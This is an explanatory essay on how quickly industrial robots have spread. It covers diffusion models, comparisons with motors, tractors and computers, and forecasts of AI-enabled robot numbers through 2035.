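Foxconn built its own robots, called Foxbots, which the IFR did not include in its Chinese figures for 2012. News reports in 2016 put the number in use at about 40,000, or 4% of the goal. That was still more robots than the entire United States had in 1990.

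### Capability, the business cycle and self-interest

Technical limits explain part of the error in the 1980s. Hunt and Hunt's low forecast included 9,200 assembly robots, a type that in 1983 existed mainly in laboratories and pilot projects. Without them, the forecast would have been 40,800, close to the actual number. But even without assembly robots, their high forecast would have been about twice the actual number, so other uses must also have grown more slowly than many people expected.

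The buyers' limits probably mattered too. The chairman of the robot maker Prab said in 1981 that robot technology was already more than American industry could readily absorb. One company that advertised for an engineer with robot experience found only one applicant who had any. Companies also wanted robots to pay for themselves in two to three years, and installations often took longer to get working than planned.

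The car makers' financial problems contributed more to the shortfall in robots than the wider economy did. The United States grew by about 4% a year from 1983 to 1990, faster than the 3.5% in Hunt and Hunt's optimistic scenario, but the number of robots fell short of even their pessimistic scenario.

Recessions usually delay robot purchases by a few years. North American orders fell by 30% in 2001, according to *North American robotics market falls 30 percent in 2001*, but sales reached a new record in 2004 (UNECE, 2005). The IFR's forecast for 2020 was also mainly wrong about timing. Installations were ahead of the forecast in 2018, fell in 2019, before the pandemic, and did not pass the level forecast for 2020 until 2021.

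Robot makers have an interest in high forecasts, and the IFR bases its forecasts partly on their opinions. The IFR's president, who presented its forecast in 2017, also ran KUKA's American business. But the IFR had the same incentive when its forecasts were too low, so self-interest cannot explain the whole pattern. In the 1980s, Engelberger's forecast was among the highest, but so was the Michigan survey's, and up to 90% of the experts in that survey came from companies that used robots. The trade body's forecast was lower than Conigliaro's.

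Buyers can also have reasons to exaggerate. Smith told the car workers' union that each extra dollar it demanded in wages made a thousand more robots look practical. A company negotiating over wages gains from sounding ready to automate, whether or not the robots can do the work.

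## How fast robots spread compared with other technologies

In the average American industry, half of the major companies had robots about 12 years after the first company did. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a stored program, took about 5 years to spread as far. But electric motors took 36 years from their first use in a factory to provide half of the mechanical power in American factories, so robots were not unusually slow. The figure for motors measures a share of power rather than a share of companies, and a different measure can change the ranking.

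### The logistic curve and Mansfield's model

The logistic curve gives a simple way to compare speeds. If *f* is the share of eventual users who have adopted a technology by year *t*, then

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here *m* is the year when half of the eventual users have adopted it, *e* is about 2.718, and *r* is the growth parameter, the rate at which use grows while there are still very few users. Rearranging the equation gives

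ln(f / (1 − f)) = r × (t − m)

The left side is −2.2 when *f* is 10%, zero at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 4.4 / *r* years, and going from 10% to 50% takes half as long. If *r* is 0.44, the two periods are 10 years and 5 years.

The American economist Edwin Mansfield proposed an explanation for this curve in 1961. He assumed that a company is more likely to adopt a technique when more of its competitors already use it. In the simplest version, a share *r* × *f* of the remaining companies adopts each year, where *f* is the share of companies that already use the technique and *r* is a constant. If *r* is 0.4 and 10% of companies use the technique, 4% of the others adopt it in the next year, which is 3.6% of all companies. When half of them use it, 20% of the others adopt it, or 10% of all companies. At 90%, new users are again only 3.6% of all companies, because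 few companies are left to adopt it.

In Mansfield's model, a technique spreads faster if it is more profitable and needs less capital. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, estimated the relationship from a dozen innovations in four industries:

1 / g = a + 0.121 × p − 0.006 × i

*g* is the number of years an innovation takes to spread from 10% to 90% of major companies. *p* is its relative profitability, which is the payback time companies require divided by the payback time the innovation offers. *i* is the initial investment as a percentage of a company's assets, and *a* is a constant for each industry, ranging from −0.134 for railroads to −0.066 for brewing.

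If companies want their money back within three years, and a machine that costs 0.5% of their assets pays for itself in two, then *p*, the required payback period divided by the actual one, is 1.5. The machine would take about 22 years to spread from 10% to 90% of railroads, but only 9 years among breweries. If it paid for itself in 18 months, the same spread among railroads would take about 10 years, or 13 if the machine cost 5% of their assets.

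The equation fits the data almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because Mansfield estimated six numbers from only 12 innovations. The equation also gives a negative speed if the payback is poor enough. The small plant in the earlier example needed 6.6 years to recover the cost of a robot cell. If its owner wanted the money back in three years, *p* would be 0.45, and the equation implies that robots would not spread among such plants in any of the four industries. That value of *p* is well outside the range of Mansfield's data, but the result is consistent with the low use of robots by small manufacturers.

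### Robots in Japan and the United States

Mansfield later applied the model to robots, using random samples of 100 major American companies and 75 Japanese ones. The table shows some of the results from *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988).

| Industry | Years from first use until half of major potential users had robots |
|---|---|
| US cars and trucks | 15 |
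| US electrical equipment | 17 |
| US steel | 3 |
| **US average, ten industries** | **12** |
| Japanese cars | 6 |
| Japanese electrical equipment | 2 |
| Japanese machinery | 15 |
| **Japanese average, four industries** | **8** |

The innovations in Mansfield's 1961 study typically took 5 to 10 years to spread to half of the companies, according to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. By this standard, robots spread slowly in the United States and at a fairly typical pace in Japan.

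Mansfield found that Japan's later start fully explained its faster pace, because Japanese companies could learn from experience in the United States and elsewhere. But it did not explain why they bought so many more robots. In 1985 the Japanese companies in the sample had four to eight times as many robots per employee as American companies in the same industries.

One reason was that Japanese companies often accepted a return of 20% a year on robots, while American ones frequently insisted on at least 30%. If yearly savings are constant, a 20% return pays back the investment in five years and a 30% return in a little over three. Mansfield estimated that Japanese companies would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied American requirements. The higher American requirements also help explain why the United States had so few robots in the 1980s despite its high wages, which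 Tani's comparison of countries could not explain.

Technologies usually take much longer to spread between countries than the few years that separated the early robot users. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. China became the largest robot market 52 years after the first Unimate began operating.

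### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

American factories first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. Steam engines still provided about 80% of the power capacity for driving machines in 1900, but electric motors provided 78% by 1929, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

In steam-powered factories, an engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many early users of electric motors replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In 1895, one such motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Connecticut. Later, factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally, they put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts.

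The last step let managers arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity prices also fell substantially after 1914, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier.

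David and Wright put the electric share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. If the ceiling was 100%, those figures imply a growth parameter of about 0.12 and a rise from 10% to 90% in roughly 35 years.

Robots have had a similar problem with old factories, so car makers install many of them during model changes. Electric motors could replace steam engines before anyone redesigned the factory, but a robot usually needs a prepared cell before it can do any work.

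### Tractors, wages and a wider range of tasks

American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920, 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960. The number reached 10% of its 1960 level in the mid-1920s and 90% about 30 years later, in the mid-1950s. From 1920 to 1960, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from more than 26 million to about 3 million, though cars replaced some of them.

Economists long thought that farmers adopted tractors too slowly. One study estimated that twice as many corn belt farmers should have owned tractors in 1929 as did. Manuelli and Seshadri disagree in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. They point out that tractor prices, adjusted for quality, fell sharply until the mid-1920s but changed little afterwards, so cheaper tractors cannot explain why adoption sped up after 1940. Farm wages fit the timing better. They stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934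 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farming with horses needed more labor than farming with tractors, so it became relatively expensive when wages rose.

Manuelli and Seshadri tested this with a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land. The farmers don't have to learn about tractors or copy their neighbours. With actual wages, prices, interest rates and tractor quality as inputs, the model reproduces the S-shaped curve of tractor adoption. An S-curve alone therefore doesn't show that a technology spread by imitation, the mechanism Mansfield assumed.

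The model also assumes that farmers can rent exactly as much tractor time as they need. Some farmers hired others to plough for them, but a small manufacturer can't easily hire a robot cell for two hours a week, because the cell contains fixtures made for that manufacturer's parts. High fixed costs are therefore more likely to have slowed the spread of robots than the spread of tractors.

Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors spread quickly in the few tasks they could do at first, but could not spread much further until manufacturers developed more versatile models. Robots have followed a similar pattern in car plants, where they took over most body welding but little of the final assembly.

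### Five technologies compared

Factories had to change less to use numerically controlled machine tools than to use robots. They had to write programs for the tools, but the new machine did much the same job as the old one, and a worker could still load and align the parts. This probably helps explain why half of the major companies in an industry adopted them in only about five years.

Personal computers took longer to reach most American homes. Ready-made models went on sale in 1977, and US Census Bureau surveys found a computer in 8% of households in 1984 and 51% in 2000. In the meantime, prices fell, software improved, and the internet gave people a new reason to buy one.

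| Technology | First used or sold | Speed | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 1961 | 12 years to half of major companies in a US industry, 8 in Japan | Prepared cells, fixtures and trained engineers |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 1950s | 5 years to half of major companies in a US industry | Programs and people to write them |
| Electric motors in US factories | 1883 | About 35 years from 10% to 90% of power capacity | Cheaper electricity and new factory layouts |
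| Tractors on US farms | Around 1910 | About 30 years from 10% to 90% of the 1960 number | Higher wages and more versatile tractors |
| Personal computers in US homes | 1977 | 16 years from 8% to 51% of households | Lower prices, better software and the internet |

The figures for robots and machine tools count from the first user in each industry rather than from 10% of users. If the first user was one of 20 major companies and adoption followed a logistic curve, the 12-year figure for American robots would correspond to about 18 years from 10% to 90%. The same method gives 12 years for Japanese robots and 7 or 8 for machine tools. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years, so robots would be near the fast end of the normal range.

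### Companies, tasks and units

That conclusion applies only to the number of large companies with at least one robot. In 2018, 57 years after the first Unimate went into service, only about a tenth of American manufacturing plants had any robots. The share of factory tasks that robots do may have grown at a different rate, but no regular survey measures it.

Estimates of how fast diesel locomotives spread depend on what is measured. Mansfield found that all major American railroads began using them within about 15 years. In his sample of 30 railroads, diesels then took an average of nine years to go from 10% to 90% of a company's locomotives, although six companies needed only three or four years. Another study, cited by Manuelli and Seshadri, put the time from 10% to 90% at 25 years for diesels overall.

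Counting robots instead of companies creates a different problem, because nobody knows how many robots the world will eventually use. The table shows logistic curves fitted to the world's stock in 2014 (1.46 million) and 2025 (5.08 million) under three assumptions about the maximum.

| Eventual number of robots | Growth parameter *r* | Years from 10% to 90% | Year when the stock reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
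| 6 million | 0.26 | 17 | 2027 |
| 10 million | 0.16 | 27 | 2039 |
| 100 million | 0.12 | 38 | 2069 |

All three curves pass exactly through both figures. Robots appear to have spread quickly if the market is nearly full and slowly if it has barely started to fill, even though the number sold so far is the same.

A more detailed model can have the same problem. Tani (1987), in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, forecast robot numbers from wages, production and the tendency of robot prices to fall as makers gain experience. The model predicted that Japan would have 117,500 advanced robots in 1995 if wages did not grow, and 1,184,000 if they grew by 4% a year. The second figure was so much higher because higher wages would increase robot sales, which would lower prices and increase sales further. Japan's total stock never exceeded 413,000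 in the 1990s, even under a wider definition of robot.

The ceiling on adoption can also move. Metcalfe notes that improvements to a technology as it spreads can change the number of potential users, and that competing technologies improve too. If the ceiling keeps growing at a steady rate, the number in use eventually grows at the same rate and never levels off.

### Are industrial robots a general-purpose technology?

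Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for inventions such as steam power and electricity that change many parts of the economy. The usual criteria are that the technology has many uses, keeps improving for a long time, and leads to other inventions that make it more valuable.

Robots have kept improving since the Unimate, and engineers have developed many inventions around them, such as machine vision and quick-change grippers. Robots could be used widely, since almost every factory has to move things. ITIF argues that robotics could become the most important technology of the next half century because so many industries move or transform physical objects. But ITIF advocates policies to support the industry, and its definition of robotics covers much more than today's factory arms.

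The evidence on actual use is weaker. The car and electronics industries still bought almost half of the industrial robots installed in 2024. Sixty-four years after industrial robots were introduced, the world had about one for every 66 manufacturing workers. By comparison, electric motors provided most of the power in American factories within 46 years.

Electric motors also had much broader economic effects than robots. David and Wright report that American manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, though higher wages and other new production methods also contributed. Robots could hardly have had such a broad direct effect in the United States when only a tenth of American plants used them.

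David and Wright also warn that economists have classed too many inventions as general-purpose technologies, and suggest that some are branches of more basic ones. Industrial robots so far seem best described as branches of this kind, since they combine electric motors with computers, both of which have far more uses than robots do. A robot that could switch between very different tasks without a new cell would have a stronger claim to be a general-purpose technology, but judging by the history of electricity, factories might still need decades to reorganise around it.

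### Generative AI spread on devices people already had

Chatbots and other generative AI systems have spread much faster than any of the machines in the comparison. By early 2026, little more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report says people adopted AI faster than the personal computer. More than half of the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

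Software of this kind belongs in a different reference class from robots because most users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Other companies had spent decades selling those devices and building the networks. A new user could start within minutes, often for free, and stop just as easily. AI companies had to build data centres, but one data centre can serve people in many countries, while a robot has to be where the work is.

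The measure of use is also broad, because it counts anyone who asks a chatbot one question a week. The number of weekly users therefore indicates how many people have access to AI and find some use for it, but not how much of their work it does.

New software can spread quickly among robots too, once the machines are in place. Amazon could use its DeepFleet model to improve the routes of a million robots, but that fleet had taken more than a decade to build.

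## What the record says about AI-enabled robots

The world's stock of robots will reach 100 million around 2057 if it keeps growing by 10% a year, or in early 2030 if it doubles every year. Which rate is the better guide depends on what limited the spread of earlier robots and how much those limits can be eased by better AI.

### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. A sudden advance in methods does not necessarily speed up products or their use by the same amount. They write that with earlier general-purpose technologies, "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years."

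Narayanan and Kapoor's closest example to robotics is the self-driving car. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar loop in hours. For cars the loop took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Companies also leave much of what they know unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of this learning to happen separately in each industry, or even in each company.

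Deploying robots also takes time. Even with a perfect controller, somebody has to make the gears, build the robot, install it, get it approved and finance it, and a car maker may wait years for its next model change before installing new robots. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already has cars that drive themselves but will need years to expand enough that most taxis are driverless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that regulation and organised opposition could slow adoption however capable the machines are.

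Adoption can lag far behind capability even when nobody has to build machines. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, cite estimates that language models can do about half of the tasks open to them at average human quality or better, while only 11% of S&P 500 companies have integrated AI deeply. They also rank 774 American occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what robots are meant to do, with pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators at the top. They call the ranking an upper bound on where robots could affect work, because it ignores cost, safety rules and what current machines can do.

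### The case that intelligence was the missing part

In 1985 General Motors was building a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that was supposed to run without people. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, its robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and GM eventually closed the factory. The arms were strong and precise enough, but they failed because they could not perceive what was in front of them.

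Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, generalises from cases like this that "hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery, but this was worth the trouble only where the person could not be present. These uses are good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work when a person controls them, but weaker evidence about speed and cost, since a nuclear laboratory can accept slow work.

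Cheap control would greatly shorten the time a robot takes to pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do so in six weeks. If installation tripled the cost to $90,000, as it does for ordinary robots, the payback time would still be only about four months, compared with 6.6 years for the small plant in the earlier example. But if the same $90,000 robot worked one shift at half a person's speed, it would save $15 an hour for 2,000 hours a year and take three years to pay back. Binder's result depends much more on how well the robot works than on its price.

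Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He combines the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on each industry's equipment. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system, including robots, could reproduce itself. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because there would be no workers for new factories.

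A simpler calculation gives similar results. If an economy can make its own weight in new machines every year and reinvests everything, it doubles in a year. If it reinvests half, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in 20.5 months, close to Binder's figure of 20.

Davidson and MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, discuss much faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Forethought studies what it calls an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines. Davidson and MacAskill expect AI to direct human workers at first. Robots and factories would then build more robots and factories without people, and eventually machines might build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week, which would require technology nobody has built yet.

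Binder thinks slow diffusion could delay the explosion by a few years but not stop it, since adding AI workers would be more like hiring skilled people than introducing cars or trains. He also accepts that growth would start slowly, with total production taking several years to double and electricity generation about four.

The two sides are partly describing different kinds of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI that people must still turn into products and supervise. Binder assumes AI that can do any cognitive work, including the engineering needed to put robots into use, and he says current systems are not close to it. His tables help show what would follow from such AI, but not when it will exist. The history of robots is therefore a better guide to the years before such AI exists than to the years after.

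### Which limits better AI removes

The table sorts the main limits on past adoption by what better AI does to them. The evidence comes from earlier sections.

| Limit on past adoption | Effect of better AI | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming every movement | Removed | The robot learns movements from examples | Neuromeka needed less than 20 minutes of data per task |
| Telling products apart | Removed | Learned vision recognises varied objects | Amazon's arms pick from mixed piles and crowded shelves |
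| Fixtures and feeders | Eased | The robot can correct for parts that are out of place | Siemens still had to add fixtures and lights |
| Soft and tangled objects | Eased | The robot reacts as the object moves | A learned controller fitted a bag into a bin in 8 of 20 attempts |
| Integration | Eased | AI can write programs, but people still connect and test equipment | Neuromeka's station took over a year |
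| Short production runs | Eased | Each new product costs less to set up | Easier programming alone brought in few small manufacturers |
| Waiting for a line to be renewed | Eased | Larger savings justify an earlier change | None yet for robots |
| Safety approval | Untouched | Someone must still establish that the whole installation is safe | The 2025 standard covers the arm, tool, part and surroundings together |
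| Supply and price of parts | Untouched | A smarter arm needs the same motors and gears | Dearer metals and chips raised Chinese robot prices in 2026 |
| Swings in demand | Untouched | Buyers can postpone investment | Installations fell by 47% in 2009 |

The "removed" group is small, but it includes the limit that made every new task expensive. Progress on that limit has surprised specialists. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought useful home robots were 15 years away, published a set of test tasks ranging from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a shirt. Robots passed the tests within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

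A robot that can do a task in a demonstration may not do it reliably. Stanford's AI Index found that humanoids failed about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026). General AI models may help make robots more reliable. In Anthropic's tests, these models controlled robot arms poorly when they did so directly, but much better when they supervised a controller trained for robots. The supervised controller did slightly worse than the same controller on its own, but the strongest models helped with tasks that the controller could not do alone.

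Several limits belong under "eased" because AI reduces the work without eliminating it. Sartor and colleagues name deployment cost, integration time and the skill needed to program and maintain a robot as major barriers, and write that AI promises to reduce all three. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that AI shifts the boundary of the structured environment but does not abolish it. The savings depend on which costs fall and by how much. In the earlier cost examples, halving everything except the arm would make a cell about a third cheaper, while eliminating only the fixtures and feeders would save at most 15%.

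The renewal of production lines is the hardest limit to classify. Car makers would have little reason to wait for a model change if a robot paid for itself in four months and could stand where a worker stood, but they would probably still wait if payback took three years.

Safety approval may even get harder. A cobot's safety rules mostly concern how hard and fast it can hit someone, which engineers can calculate. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot told to clean a kitchen must also know not to mix bleach with ammonia, and that switching off a building's electricity is safe only during planned maintenance. Force limits don't cover such cases, and nobody can test every instruction a customer might give. Papers on general robot models also rarely report on simpler precautions, such as whether the robot can stop safely or recover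 after a failure, according to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026).

Learned control also requires training data, which programmed robots do not need. The speed of progress in AI-enabled robots depends partly on the supply of good data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Text for language models was already on the internet, but someone has to record most robot data by operating a robot, or generate it in a simulation that may differ from the real world.

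### The first counts of AI-enabled robots

About 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) were sold worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The count covers robots meant for commercial and professional use, not research or entertainment. Most applications were still specialised, and many needed a person to control the robot remotely, so the sales figure does not show how many robots work on their own. The IFR lists safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case as the main obstacles.

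*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, puts total humanoid production in 2025 at about 16,000, including small models and those for research.

Robotaxis do more paid work. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target was 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). State data show that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, and drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Robotaxis need no integrator and can use existing roads, so they avoid some of the limits on factory robots, but safety approval has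 mattered more for them.

Nobody publishes a world total for robot arms with learned control. The IFR sorts arms by type, application and customer, but not by how their controllers work. Amazon's few thousand grasping arms are the largest known group, but that figure is uncertain because an arm may use a learned method to choose where to grip and a conventional program for everything else.

### Why growth from a tiny base says little

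Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they think the trend is probably anomalous. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand is a poor guide to how many robots factories would want for production.

High percentage growth is also easier from a small base. One order for 7,000 full-size humanoids would have doubled the market in 2025, while an order for 7,000 conventional arms would have raised installations by about 1%. The American stock of robots grew 80% a year in the 1960s, starting from a single robot, but that rate was no guide to growth over the next thirty years.

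The larger categories grow more slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of four-legged robots, at 81,000 in 2025, doubles every 10 months. Drone production, at about 16 million, doubles every 33 months, and production of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, at about 33 million, doubles every 42 months. They estimate that production of robotic arms doubles every 98 months, which is growth of 9% a year. That seems too fast for recent years, since the IFR's installation figures rose by only about 3% a year between 2022 and 2025.

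Fast growth from a small base rules out some explanations for slow adoption, but it doesn't show how large the market is. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars on schedule, that will rule out the claims that people refuse to ride in them or that regulators never allow them. Better evidence would be repeat orders from companies that have used the robots for a year, and a falling number of remote operators per robot.

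### From 5 million to 100 million and a billion

The time a stock takes to grow from one size to another at a constant rate *g* is

years = ln(target / start) / ln(1 + *g*)

Growing from 5 million to 100 million robots is a 20-fold increase, which would take about 31 years at 10% a year (ln(20) / ln(1.1) = 3.00 / 0.0953). The table gives the time for four growth rates, each based on a historical case. The last column estimates how many robots factories would have to install in 2026 for growth at that rate to start that year, including about 200,000 to replace old ones.

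| Growth per year | 100 million | 1 billion | Historical case | Duration and starting size | Needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 years | 56 years | World stock since 2014 (12% on average, 9% lately) | 11 years from 1.46 million | 0.7 million |
| 25% | 13 years | 24 years | China's stock since 2015 | 10 years from 256,000 | 1.5 million |
| 47% | 8 years | 14 years | Tani's eight countries, 1980 to 1984 | 4 years from 21,000 | 2.6 million |
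| 100% | 4 years | 8 years | Amazon's fleet, 2014 to 2019 (over 100% on average) | 5 years from 1,300 | 5.2 million |

Growth was faster where the starting stock was smaller. Amazon's case is weaker than its average suggests, because much of the increase came in the first seven months, and from the end of 2014 the fleet grew by 78% a year. Two other cases support the 47% rate over longer periods. The stock in Tani's countries grew by 44% a year over the full decade from 1974, starting from 2,600 robots, and Amazon's fleet grew by 49% a year for more than ten years, starting from 15,000. No case in the table has both growth of 47% or more and a stock of over a million.

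The 25% rate has some support at a larger scale. Production of drones and wheeled robots grew by about 29% and 22% a year from 2022 to 2025, when makers were already building millions of each. But these are mostly cheap machines that need no installation, and the figures measure yearly production rather than the number in use.

The last column also shows why the faster rates cannot start immediately. Growing the stock by 47% would require more than four times as many installations in 2026 as in 2025, and doubling it would require almost nine times as many. Makers would need several years to expand before the stock could grow that fast, so the times in the table are too short if counted from today.

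The starting point matters just as much. The 5 million robots are mostly programmed arms. New software could make some of them more useful, but most already do their jobs well in cells built for them. If we start instead from 20,000 AI-enabled robots, an invented round number, reaching 100 million requires a 5,000-fold increase. That would take 12 years at 100% annual growth, 22 years at 47% and 38 years at 25%.

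### Converting car factories

Advocates of a fast build-out instead compare it to wartime arms production. During the Second World War, car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates how many robots a similar conversion could produce. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg. If half of that capacity could go into 80 kg robots, factories could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks that rate is possible in perhaps under five years.

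Demand could be large enough to justify a thousandfold increase in production if the robots worked well. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% every time production doubles, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107). If it ran day and night for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd notes that this assumes robots that can truly replace people, and that demand will be lower if they perform badly.

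However, weight is a poor measure of what a car factory could make, because a humanoid needs many precision gears of kinds that cars use in smaller numbers. Denain and Rivière's typical design includes six planetary gears and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary gears and 2 million cycloidal gears a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. A billion humanoids would require 2,000 times that annual output.

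Denain and Rivière also collected growth rates from past emergencies. The last column of the table applies each rate to that 2,000-fold increase.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 7 |
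| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 12 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times | 14 |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 27 |

To meet Todd's five years, gear makers would therefore have to match the fastest wartime growth and sustain it until output was 2,000 times as high. The rubber programme's growth rate was also high partly because it started from almost nothing. But gears are easier to make than computer chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are also already expanding quickly.

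Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots could be made per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. If production accelerated as it did in the most comparable emergencies, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year. Looking at factories and parts directly, they find 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although Ford converted a large plant in Kentucky to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

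Scaling up robot production also requires buyers. Governments at war guaranteed to buy the tanks. Suppliers of humanoid parts currently have little reason to expand because demand is too low, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Todd replied that profit margins of 90% or more would create huge incentives, but that incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war.

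Todd expects the build-up to take much longer if car factories aren't converted. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years even if output doubles every year. Todd treats growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound, and guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. The robot industry's longest unbroken run of growth averaged 18% a year, well below Todd's lower bound.

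### Combining several reference classes

The usual way to forecast from several historical cases is to weight each by the probability that the future will resemble it, then test how much the answer changes with the weights. The example below uses this method to estimate the number of robots at the end of 2035. Its weights are invented, so its results are not a prediction.

The two sides disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, so it helps to weight the growth cases separately for two possibilities. One set of weights applies if robots still need prepared surroundings for most jobs. The other applies if, early in the period, robots become able to do most manual jobs without prepared surroundings. The combined weights use a 30% probability for the second possibility. The 10% growth case, for example, has a weight of 70% in the first set and 10% in the second, so its combined weight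 is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10% = 52%.

| Historical case | Growth per year | Robots in 2035 | Weight if robots need prepared surroundings | Weight if they do not | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World since 2014 | 10% | 13 million | 70% | 10% | 52% |
| China since 2015 | 25% | 47 million | 25% | 30% | 26.5% |
| Eight countries, 1980s | 47% | 236 million | 5% | 40% | 15.5% |
| Amazon's early fleet | 100% | 5.1 billion | 0% | 20% | 6% |

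Only the two fastest cases pass 100 million by 2035, so the chance of doing so is 15.5% + 6%, or about 22%. That chance depends heavily on the probability of capable robots. If that probability were 10% instead of 30%, the chance would fall to about 11%, and at 60% it would rise to 38%. The weights within each set matter less. Moving 10 percentage points from the 47% case to the 25% case in the column for capable robots would lower the overall chance by only 3 points.

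A single number is much less stable. The probability-weighted average of the four outcomes is 363 million robots, but 85% of that comes from the Amazon case, which has a probability of only 6%. Averaging the growth rates before calculating the total gives about 23% a year and 41 million robots. The median, which the total is as likely to exceed as not, is 13 million, but with only four cases it would jump to 47 million if the probability of capable robots rose from 30% to 34%.

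The forecaster should also check whether each case is physically possible at the new scale. Doubling every year until 2035 would mean adding more than 2.5 billion robots in the last year. If the doubling lasted four years and growth then fell to 25% a year, the Amazon case would give about 305 million robots. The weighted average would drop from 363 million to 74 million, but the chance of passing 100 million would stay the same.

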